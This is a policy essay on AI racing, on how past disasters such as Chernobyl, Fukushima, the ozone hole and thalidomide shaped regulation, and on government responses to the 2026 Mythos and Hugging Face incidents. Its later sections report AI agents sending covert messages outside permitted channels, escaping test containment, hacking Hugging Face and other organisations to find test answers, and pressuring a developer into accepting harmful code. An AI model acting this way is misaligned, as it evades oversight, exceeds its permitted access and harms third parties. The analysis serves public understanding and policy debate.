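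This shows that frontier developers can slow down for a few weeks without being forced to, but they may still be racing. In Gan's model, even racing labs accept a delay that removes enough danger, and a known gap in safeguards is about the easiest danger to remove. If a developer gave up its lead for many months over a risk that hadn't yet caused an incident, that would be much better evidence that it wasn't racing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the temporary changes were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

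### What insiders say

The most senior warning came from Pachocki at OpenAI. In "An Alien Mind", an essay published in September, he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He also called the idea of racing forward at all costs absurd. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra a few days before the essay appeared. The release is compatible with his warning, because "for much longer" allows for further models and he gave no date or capability at which the company should stop.

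Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger publicly supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

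Hubinger's statement comes close to supporting the first claim, since he considers the danger enormous and works for a company that is increasing it. But he didn't say he stays because of money or rivals. He may think a careful developer at the frontier makes a catastrophe less likely than a careless one would. Anthropic's policy relies on the same argument, which is the company's usual answer to people like Coxon. Tan's saviour premium, the extra incentive to deploy before a less trusted rival, comes from the same reasoning.

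On 8 October Yoshua Bengio urged employees who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. Whether this would help depends on how the companies respond. If Freedman is right that OpenAI paused partly to keep its researchers, then researchers can influence a company by threatening to leave, but each can carry out the threat only once. Those who leave can speak more freely, but the company loses people who might have noticed the next fault. Anthropic's argument for staying at the frontier also applies to its staff, and has the same weakness, because it can justify taking part however dangerous the work becomes.

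Insiders' testimony matters because they know things that outsiders don't, but it is a biased sample. People who think their employer is careful rarely publish a resignation letter saying so, and some of those who stay own shares that a pause could make less valuable. Axios lists four departures of ethics and safety leaders from OpenAI by August without giving their reasons, so counting them as protests would be a guess.

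### Competition, optimism or disagreement

Several explanations fit most of this record. A developer may release a model early because a rival is close, because its leaders think the danger is small, because they are impatient for the benefits, or because they honestly read unclear evidence differently from their critics. In Gan's model, too, rivalry isn't needed to explain the pace if labs put the chance of catastrophe at full speed below about 12%. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is an estimate of something different, and even if the two were comparable, it could be above or below 12%.

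The closest thing to a natural experiment came in August 2026, when two companies with similar products and similar public fears took opposite positions on slowing down within days of each other. Even this case is ambiguous. Competition alone can't explain the difference, since each was the other's main competitor. They may have disagreed about the risk, or their safeguards may have differed in quality. Their accidents also differed. OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environment, whereas Anthropic's models got into other systems after staff mistakenly gave them internet access.

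The companies also decide what the public learns. OpenAI announced its pauses, but no developer announces a test that it decided not to run, so the public record probably makes developers look more careful than they are. News coverage may have the opposite effect, because reporters write about broken promises more often than kept ones.

The clauses about rivals could eventually provide better evidence. OpenAI has promised to say publicly if it ever weakens its safeguards because a competitor has released a dangerous model, and such a statement would link a specific loss of safety to a specific rival. Anthropic's conditional commitments could show whether a developer becomes more careful when its rivals do. If its competitors proved that they had contained the risk and Anthropic then delayed a model to match them, this would suggest that fear of less careful rivals had kept it from being more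 cautious, but if it still found reasons not to delay, competition would look more like an excuse.

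## Whether past disasters led to regulation

Disasters have sometimes led to strict safety laws, mostly where someone had already prepared the rules. But a study of natural disasters across 85 countries found no detectable effect on policy. OpenAI's pauses lasted weeks, and a much longer delay would probably need government backing.

The chief executive who told Stuart Russell that a Chernobyl-scale disaster was the best case expected governments to regulate AI only after such a disaster. According to Noema, he thought that without one, governments would stay out and "a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe" would follow. Geoffrey Hinton thinks a Chernobyl-style catastrophe is only a matter of time, as Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI*. If both are right, governments will regulate AI, but only after a deadly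 disaster.

### Policy windows and focusing events

*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard explanation of reform after a disaster, which comes from a 1984 book by the political scientist John Kingdon. Problems compete for officials' attention, experts work out possible solutions, and the public mood and the balance of power shift, all largely independently. When a recognised problem, a workable solution and favourable politics coincide, a policy window opens and a large change in law becomes possible. The window soon closes, so it mostly helps people who already have a proposal and are waiting for a problem to attach it to.

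Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis that pushes a problem up the agenda. Thomas Birkland defined the term more strictly in *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His "potential focusing event" is sudden and fairly rare, causes or reveals harm to a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. He wrote "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will get. The word also avoids a circular argument, because if only events that changed policy counted, focusing events would change policy by definition.

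Some AI dangers do not fit this definition well. Passive loss of control, for example, does not happen suddenly. When an agent escapes inside a company's network, the company may know weeks before anyone else.

Attention to a disaster also isn't enough to bring about regulation. DeLeo and colleagues point out that school shootings in the United States get a great deal of attention but seldom change the law. On such divisive issues, each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem. In contrast, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

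### Three nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The instruments showed it as closed, so the operators didn't realise the reactor was losing cooling water, and part of the core melted. About 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had come out 12 days earlier. The two million people around the plant received an average radiation dose of about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator. Investigators found no detectable effect on anyone's health.

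The accident still changed the industry. The NRC tightened its requirements for plant design and operator training, and it placed at least two resident inspectors at every plant, expanding a programme begun in 1977. Power companies set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The NRC concludes that these changes made reactors much safer, although it is partly judging its own work. No treaty followed, since hardly any radiation had escaped and the United States could fix the faults itself.

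The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. About 30 people died within months, the authorities evacuated some 116,000, and fallout spread across Europe. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish plant detected radiation on 28 April. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted two binding conventions. One obliges a country to warn others of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and the other sets out how countries help each other in an emergency. The convention on warnings came into force a month later and now has 136 parties, according to OECD-NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

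The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could work this fast because it had already done much of the drafting. It had sent its members model agreements on emergency assistance in 1967. It published guidelines on assistance in January 1984 and on reporting accidents across borders a year later, according to the foreword to its *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). On 21 May 1986, the agency's board asked for two agreements that took account of these guidelines (IAEA Bulletin, 1986). Experts from 62 countries then wrote the drafts in less than four weeks, from 21 July to 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986).

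Chernobyl, which people often cite when they expect a disaster to bring regulation, led to two conventions in 1986, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on helping them respond. Neither told any country how to build or run a reactor, and governments give up little by promising to warn their neighbours. They didn't adopt a treaty on the safety of the plants themselves until 1994, and it relies mainly on countries reviewing each other's reports. The AI equivalent of the 1986 conventions would be a duty to tell other governments when a system escapes, and developers could still work as fast as before.

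Fukushima shows that binding international safety rules can be hard to get even after a disaster. After the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, reactors at Japan's Fukushima plant melted down and 80,000 people had to leave their homes (Eco-Business' *IAEA states back post-Fukushima nuclear safety plan*). That September, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted a voluntary action plan that did not require countries to admit outside inspectors. Canada called it a "timid response", according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Agency's Board Adopts Safety Plan* (2011). Yukiya Amano, the agency's head, argued that more transparency would give countries an incentive to carry out the plan (IAEA, 2011).

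Switzerland tried to go further in December 2013, when it proposed a binding amendment to the 1994 treaty on how countries design and construct nuclear plants, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015). In February 2015, 77 countries adopted a non-binding declaration instead. The United States and Russia had opposed the amendment, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*. Switzerland's chief nuclear regulator said in Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* that many countries feared the cost of refitting old plants, and that some would have found it hard to ratify a changed treaty at home. Several governments acted alone, including Japan, which replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012, and Germany, which decided to close all its reactors.

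### The ozone hole, two drug laws and a pandemic

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the only treaty among these cases that limited production. In 1974 two chemists argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Chemical companies resisted regulation for a decade. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed 28 months later to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, then tightened the limits to a near-total ban.

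Governments had prepared for years. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and a framework treaty was ready for signature two months before scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole. DuPont, the largest producer, was developing substitutes that it could sell in place of CFCs. The hole was a warning without a disaster, because nobody had died suddenly and most of the harm lay in the future. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before they had conclusive proof that CFCs had caused the hole, while the research flights that supplied it were still under way.

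American drug law shows that the regulation that follows a disaster depends heavily on which proposal is already under consideration. In 1937 a company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent, killing more than 100 people, many of them children. No law had required the company to test the product for safety. A bill to replace the old drug law had been before Congress since 1933, and in June 1938 Congress passed a version that required companies to show a new drug was safe before selling it.

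The second law followed thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide. Few were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US drug regulator, had kept the drug off the market by repeatedly asking for more evidence. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent three years investigating the drug industry, mainly over high prices, and his bill was in trouble. *The Washington Post* published Kelsey's story in July 1962, and less than three months later Congress passed the bill without his main measures on prices. The law is best known for requiring proof that a drug works, but thalidomide did work as a sedative. Kefauver's bill was ready before the outcry, and only part of it concerned the kind of harm that had caused the outcry.

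COVID-19 probably killed at least 15 million people, far more than all the other events here combined, but its effect on international law was slow and weak. The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation. The agreement has no direct means of enforcement, the United States stayed out, and negotiators postponed deciding how countries would share dangerous pathogens. The SARS outbreak of 2003 killed fewer than 800 people, but within two years it led to stronger binding rules on reporting diseases. The WHO had been revising those rules since 1995.

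DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because experts had expected a pandemic, the disease spread over weeks rather than striking suddenly, and it hit everywhere. The pandemic dominated the news and the business of Congress, but by early 2021 policymakers had not yet learned much from it that they could apply to similar hazards.

### Testing five conditions

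One proposed explanation of these differences is that a warning event leads to an international agreement when five conditions hold: a capable institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, political interests are aligned, and a solution is ready. The two drug laws were domestic, but the other five cases allow a rough test of this explanation. Several entries in the table are matters of judgement.

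| Event | Institution | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Aligned politics | Ready solution | Binding international rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | None |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two conventions in 5 months |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Not yet proven | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Production limits in 28 months |
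| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Yes | None |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Weak agreement after 5 years |

A clear cause does not seem to be necessary. Governments reached agreements on ozone and pandemics while the causes were still unclear, and two accidents with well-understood causes produced no treaty. Harm across borders best matches which events led to agreements. All five events had a suitable institution, so the comparison can't show whether one is needed, although it is hard to see how a new body could have brought the Soviet Union and its rivals together within weeks in 1986. Aligned politics is the least informative condition, because it is easily inferred from the agreement itself.

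Five cases are too few to determine which of the five conditions matter most, but the pattern isn't encouraging for an AI treaty. A serious AI accident today would probably resemble COVID-19 more than Chernobyl, with a disputed cause and two rival powers blaming each other. No international body has both the technical expertise and the diplomatic standing in AI that the IAEA had in nuclear power.

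Disasters appear to lead to domestic laws more easily than to treaties. Three Mile Island and both drug cases led to strict rules in the United States, even though thalidomide had harmed few Americans. A frightening AI accident is therefore more likely to produce a national law than a global agreement. An American law could cover many of the leading developers, but their Chinese rivals would still be free to race.

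### Disasters that changed nothing

Famous cases make disasters seem to lead to regulation more often than they do, because people remember the ones that did. Suppose that 10 out of 100 accidents lead to a new law, and historians write about nine of those ten and nine of the other 90. A reader of their books finds 18 cases, half of which led to a law, although the true rate is one in ten. These cases also leave out laws passed before any accident, and the accidents those laws prevented.

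Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, avoided this problem by studying 85 countries whether or not anything notable had happened there. Under a United Nations framework, governments scored their own progress on 22 measures against disasters, such as early warning, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers compared scores from 2007–2011 with those from 2011–2015 to see whether countries improved more if their disasters in the first period had been unusually frequent or severe by their own historical standards.

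About three-quarters of the countries reported progress in reducing disaster risk, but hard-hit countries made no more progress than the others and, if anything, slightly less. This was true whether the researchers looked at deaths, people affected, economic losses or the number of events, and it remained true when they allowed for a country's income and the type of hazard. Chile and Japan, both rich countries, had losses far above their long-term averages, but Chile's score rose by 0.85 points, the second-largest increase of all, while Japan's didn't change. Daniel Nohrstedt, who led the study, thinks the politics after a disaster explains the result, according to Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* (2021). In a later paper, his team listed ten common "truisms" about disasters that it wanted to challenge, including the idea that disasters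 lead to policy change (CNDS, 2021).

The study is strong evidence that disasters do not usually bring reform, but weaker evidence about the most extreme disasters. Governments graded themselves, and the scores cover general preparedness rather than particular laws. Japan's score did not change, for example, even though the earthquake led the country to rebuild its nuclear regulator. Averages over four years can also hide the effect of a single shocking event.

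Unlike an earthquake, an AI accident would also have a developer behind it whose conduct the law could restrict. Reformers would therefore have a clearer target than after a natural disaster, but they would face a rich opponent.

### The case against waiting

Some campaigners openly hope for a warning event. It might convince people who dismiss loss of control as science fiction. Everyone would see it at the same time, so a politician could demand strict rules without looking eccentric. But these campaigners are often hoping that a moderate number of people will die, and anyone who acted on that hope would have a reason to leave small faults unfixed.

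A smaller disaster also might not come first. Many industries have minor accidents before major ones because the same faults cause both. But an AI system able to resist human control might behave well until it could succeed, so its first serious failure could be the last one people can learn from. Even if, fairly optimistically, a smaller disaster had a 70% chance of coming first and then a 50% chance of producing adequate rules in time, waiting for one would work only 35% of the time.

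Regulation prompted by an AI disaster could come too late. Governments adopted or signed the Chernobyl conventions five months after the event that prompted them, the 1938 drug law after eight months, the Oil Pollution Act after 17 and the Montreal Protocol after 28, and nobody had to comply until later. In the scenario behind Gan's model of racing labs, the dangerous period lasts 18 months. If a warning event came halfway through, only the two fastest of these responses would be adopted before the period ended.

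People may also blame the event on something other than AI. Imagine that an AI agent managing a regional power grid causes a week-long blackout. The grid operator blames a faulty update, the supplier blames the operator's settings, and a senator suspects foreign hackers. By the time investigators identify the agent as the cause eight months later, most people have stopped following the story. An engineered virus would be even harder to trace to AI, since scientists have not settled the origin of COVID-19. Cyberattacks that worsened gradually might cause no alarm, because each would resemble the last.

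Even if people correctly understand what caused a disaster, they may respond in the wrong way. After an attack by AI agents, a government might buy better AI for its own defence. The United States responded to the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 by spending more on missiles and space. In Tan's model, too, a lesser disaster speeds up the race if each side trusts its own system more than its rival's.

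Nohrstedt and colleagues note that pressure to "do something" after a disaster can push politicians into hasty and disproportionate measures. The response to Three Mile Island may be an example. Tighter regulation made reactors safer but also more expensive, power companies cancelled many planned plants, and the NRC approved no new ones until 2012. Orders were already falling before the accident, so the accident doesn't explain the whole decline. But where companies burned coal instead, people breathed dirtier air, so the tighter regulation probably added to the harm from pollution.

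The 1938 and 1962 laws suggest that it is useful to draft a proposal and find sponsors for it before a disaster, and this work is just as necessary if no disaster comes. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues that governments should prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot" (Miotti, 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*). The evidence on disasters is a reason not to wait, but it does not by itself justify any particular rule, let alone a step as large as a prohibition.

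*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for better evidence to delay regulation. It still argues that the first task of AI regulation is to produce more evidence, through rules that help people find and study the risks. Such rules would also make it harder to explain an accident away.

### Rules made without a disaster

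Governments have sometimes restricted a technology before it caused a disaster. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 banned military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit. A 1995 protocol banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had used them widely.

These were comparatively easy cases. Nuclear weapons in orbit offered little that missiles on the ground did not, so neither superpower gave up much. The space treaty also followed two warnings in 1962, when an American nuclear test in space damaged several satellites and the Cuban missile crisis in October frightened both governments. A limit on frontier AI, however, would require companies and countries to give up something they expect to be enormously valuable.

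One reply is that AI is different because it threatens the people who make the laws. Politicians could wait for a drug scandal before acting because it would probably not hurt them, but an escaped superintelligence would harm everyone. On this view, politicians who understood the danger would treat AI as they treat the threat of war. Nuclear weapons are the best historical parallel, and they show that understanding a danger in advance can start a race instead of preventing one. Governments grasped how destructive an atomic bomb would be before anyone had built one, and they responded by starting to build bombs, partly because they feared Germany would get there first.

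The opposing view is that abstract danger rarely motivates people. The Argument's poll partly supports this, since voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to make AI a priority. Better arguments alone may therefore not be enough to motivate them.

However, a vivid event doesn't have to be deadly. As far as anyone can tell, the accident at Three Mile Island harmed nobody's health, and scientists found the ozone hole through measurements. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 injured nobody either. Yet within a year legislators had rewritten parts of the European Union's AI Act to cover such systems, and Britain and the United States had announced government institutes to test them, though none of these measures set a binding international limit.

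## What the warnings of 2026 changed

Governments received two serious warnings about AI in 2026, though neither event is known to have injured anyone. In April, Anthropic revealed that its model Claude Mythos was unusually good at finding weaknesses in other people's software. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company Hugging Face. After the April warning, the US government began to intervene in the release of models. The July breach led mainly to inquiries, lawsuits and bills that had not become law by early December.

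### The Mythos alarm

On 20 March the Trump administration published a framework for AI legislation that would have left American companies largely free, so that they could stay ahead of China, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April but gave access only to selected companies, such as Apple and Google, because of the damage it could do in the wrong hands. That same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of Wall Street banks to make sure the banks were protecting themselves against Mythos and similar models, Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports.

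Officials soon turned from the banks to the developers. *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) describes agreements in May that let a federal testing institute examine some models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, wanted developers to release future models only "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". He suggested this rule before any AI disaster comparable to the 1937 poisonings that led Congress to impose it on drug companies.

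The government didn't go that far. President Trump's executive order in June only invited developers to submit models for testing. But later that week, officials imposed export controls on Mythos and its public counterpart, Fable, because Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone, including its own staff. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, after Anthropic strengthened the safeguards. The Brennan Center notes that officials acted before the order's testing process could have started. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes a series of such interventions in individual companies, without clear rules, while Congress was "frozen on AI".

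So a government that had opposed regulation acted about ten weeks after a warning in which no one was harmed. That counts against the claim that governments act only after a disaster. But these officials mainly feared that hackers would misuse a model, so they concentrated on public releases. OpenAI held back its model GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request, then released it widely on 9 July after talks about its safeguards. The next day, agents in one of OpenAI's internal tests began their attack on Hugging Face. An unreleased model drove most of the attack, but some agents ran on Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI gives its public products.

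### The breach at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that other developers share. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking ability in an environment that should have kept them off the internet, and they broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of these dates:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
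| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents, outside the permitted channels |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees such messages and forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | Staff investigate an outage that the agents have caused; they later repair the system and resume testing |
| 8 July | The agents get back onto the internet |
| 10–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face and extend their access |
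| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an unknown AI system has attacked it |
| 19–20 July | An alert at OpenAI leads staff to connect their agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |

OpenAI took about nine days to notice the attack, and almost ten weeks passed between the first message and the discovery of where the agents' behaviour had led. The managers who dealt with the outage in July didn't know about the messages that another team had seen in May. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, though accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first announcement that its own security team had discovered the activity. In August one of its engineers told a conference that staff hadn't realised the agents were out again until Hugging Face reported the attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely.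 Then it went rogue* (2026).

The agents reached dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. They also used four accounts on other online services. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. The agents didn't improve their test scores, because most already had the answers that OpenAI's scoring system required. These agents wrongly believed that the system would check how they had found the answers.

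About 700 agents took part in the attack, out of roughly 1,200 that exchanged messages and 10,000 that OpenAI had launched, according to testimony reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Some agents read the messages and declined to join in. The figures come from an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7–13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The public therefore depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of the missed signs in May.

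OpenAI's disclosure led other developers to check their own tests. Anthropic began a review on 23 July and reported a week later, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that its models had broken into three organisations. The earliest incident dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. In the worst case, the model recognised that its target was real and carried on. In another, a newer model stopped once it recognised this, although Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

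Anthropic had searched 141,006 test runs with the help of AI agents but missed a fourth incident, from January. It found this incident in August while preparing material for METR, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. Meta disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real company with the same name as the fictitious target in a test. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had created online profiles to press a software developer into accepting harmful code, but the developer refused. Agents at the Chinese company Moonshot AI had also broken out of containment, according to Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026).

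The breach at Hugging Face made several hidden failures public. Nobody knows how many remain undiscovered, because developers find them by searching their own records and usually decide for themselves whether to report them. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026) argues that no existing policy on frontier AI would have required OpenAI to tell the public or a government about the breach.

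### Carelessness or capability

OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot" about what capable agents can do. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) thinks this description also advertises the company's product, although she doesn't suggest OpenAI staged the breach. In her view, the company switched off its own safeguards, built a poor enclosure and then described the result "in the register of awe". The security specialist Dan Guido called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

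Klonick concludes that the models escaped "because someone left the door open". That fits Anthropic's and Meta's incidents well, because a testing contractor's environment gave the models internet access by mistake. It fits OpenAI's less well, because its agents were highly capable and got out through flaws that nobody had known about. But OpenAI was also careless. It concedes that it was not monitoring the agents' reasoning on these tests, although it already did so elsewhere, and it estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

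Some security experts were unimpressed. Snehal Antani, whose company builds AI agents for cyber defence, told Axios that his team had seen similar escapes in 2019, and he accused frontier developers of "fear-mongering". But if specialists have known about the problem for seven years, developers that failed to prepare for it have less excuse.

The dispute affects what governments should do. A law requiring an emergency shutdown mechanism addresses the danger of a machine that is too powerful. Klonick would rather require incident reports, independent audits and liability, which address carelessness by companies. An agent that can find unknown flaws probably calls for both approaches, since a shutdown mechanism is useless until someone notices the escape.

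Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who supported the attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023, told *The Washington Post* that OpenAI and Anthropic were "not taking the time to do things well". The missing monitoring and the decision to restart the tests within days of the outage both fit her explanation, but neither shows that pressure from a rival was the cause. A company without competitors could also have neglected its internal tests, especially if it thought that only released models were dangerous.

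### Letters, a hearing and lawsuits

The day after OpenAI's disclosure, a Democrat and a Republican in the House presented a bill on emergency shutdowns. On 31 July the advocacy group Public Citizen published *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), in which it and dozens of other organisations asked for an investigation. Many of the signatories were environmental groups, perhaps because local opposition to data centres has brought them into AI politics. In early August, 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken the law and instructed it to keep its records. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democrat, wrote to both OpenAI and Anthropic about their security.

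Senator Josh Hawley announced a formal investigation into OpenAI on 10 September, 51 days after the company's disclosure. He demanded internal communications and technical details by 1 October and accused OpenAI of withholding important facts from its August report (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed account. Also on 10 September, Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

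This activity had other causes besides the breach. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic two days earlier, and Hawley cited his warning in the letter. OpenAI's August report had also given Hawley new material. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill, and that people familiar with the talks attributed them largely to Coxon's resignation. Coxon's warning was probably more persuasive because agents had just escaped, so its influence is hard to separate from that of the breach.

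Hawley's subcommittee, which normally deals with disaster management, held its hearing on 30 September. Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation to testify. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, told the senators, "These are our warning shots." Hawley argued that a company should pay for damage its systems cause. The law professor Paul Ohm replied that victims might already be able to sue for negligence or product liability, but that the courts' rulings would be confusing. He added that criminal law usually depends on proving human intent, which is hard when an autonomous system acts.

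The senators also disagreed about China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said China wouldn't pause if the United States did, and the Democrat Gary Peters shared her worry. Another Democrat, Ruben Gallego, doubted that a government that severely restricts the internet would let AI agents operate without control. His argument is persuasive about agents inside China but less so about the race, because a government can control its agents tightly and still train new models as fast as possible.

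Campaigners also went to court. On 29 September the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. The group is not seeking damages, only an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit". On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits made a much broader request, asking a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. According to Claims Journal, they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on warnings by the companies' own leaders. If they won, the court would impose something close to a common limit, though only on these five developers.

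The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as CBS News reported. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The commission is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, which is well suited to cases where a company has misled its customers but less so to cases where it has openly taken a risk.

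Bullis (2026) counted "dozens" of AI bills by 14 September, including some to help the industry (*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). By 16 September, the window for Congress to act before the November elections was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*. Some House Democrats asked to delay the recess so that members could pass safeguards first (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). By early December, none of the bills that would bind frontier developers had become law.

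The Democratic wave in the elections could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). But a new law would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to favour light regulation, which his employer, the libertarian Cato Institute, wants.

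### Europe's first case

The European Union already had a law it could use. On 2 August its AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for the most powerful models, a date the Act had set long before the breach. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over some documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The office asked about security, including whether models run in environments they can't escape.

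Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that in early December the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. Officially, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. It could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. For OpenAI, that would be about $800 million at the rate of its second-quarter revenue, or as much as its operations lost every six days in that quarter. A fine would therefore not ruin OpenAI, although an order to change its testing might cost it more.

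The case could also fail because the AI Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking argue that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies that broadly. If they are right, Europe's law has the same gap as the American tests, since it would cover the models a company sells but not the more dangerous ones it may be using internally.

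### How 2026 compares with earlier disasters

Earlier disasters suggested five conditions under which a warning might lead to an international agreement. The two warnings of 2026 met some of them, though several of these ratings are debatable:

| Condition | Mythos, April | Hugging Face, July |
|---|---|---|
| A capable institution | Partly | Partly |
| A clear cause | Yes | Yes, but with disputed blame |
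| Harm across borders | Potentially | Hardly any |
| Aligned politics | Partly | No |
| A ready solution | Partly | Partly |

The cause of the July breach was clearer than one might expect for an AI accident. OpenAI accepted responsibility five days after Hugging Face's announcement, and outside investigators confirmed much of the story. But establishing the cause depended on OpenAI's candour and on a victim skilled enough to recognise an AI attack. A less forthcoming developer could have left the cause uncertain.

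Cross-border harm was the condition most closely associated with the earlier agreements, but there was almost none here. OpenAI's agents left messages for each other on a German wiki and on the personal websites of Polish technology workers, which was little more than a nuisance. In the autumn the Commission was still trying to find out whether the breaches had affected any European organisations. Mythos was more alarming in this respect, because banks and hospitals in every country depend on software that such a model could attack.

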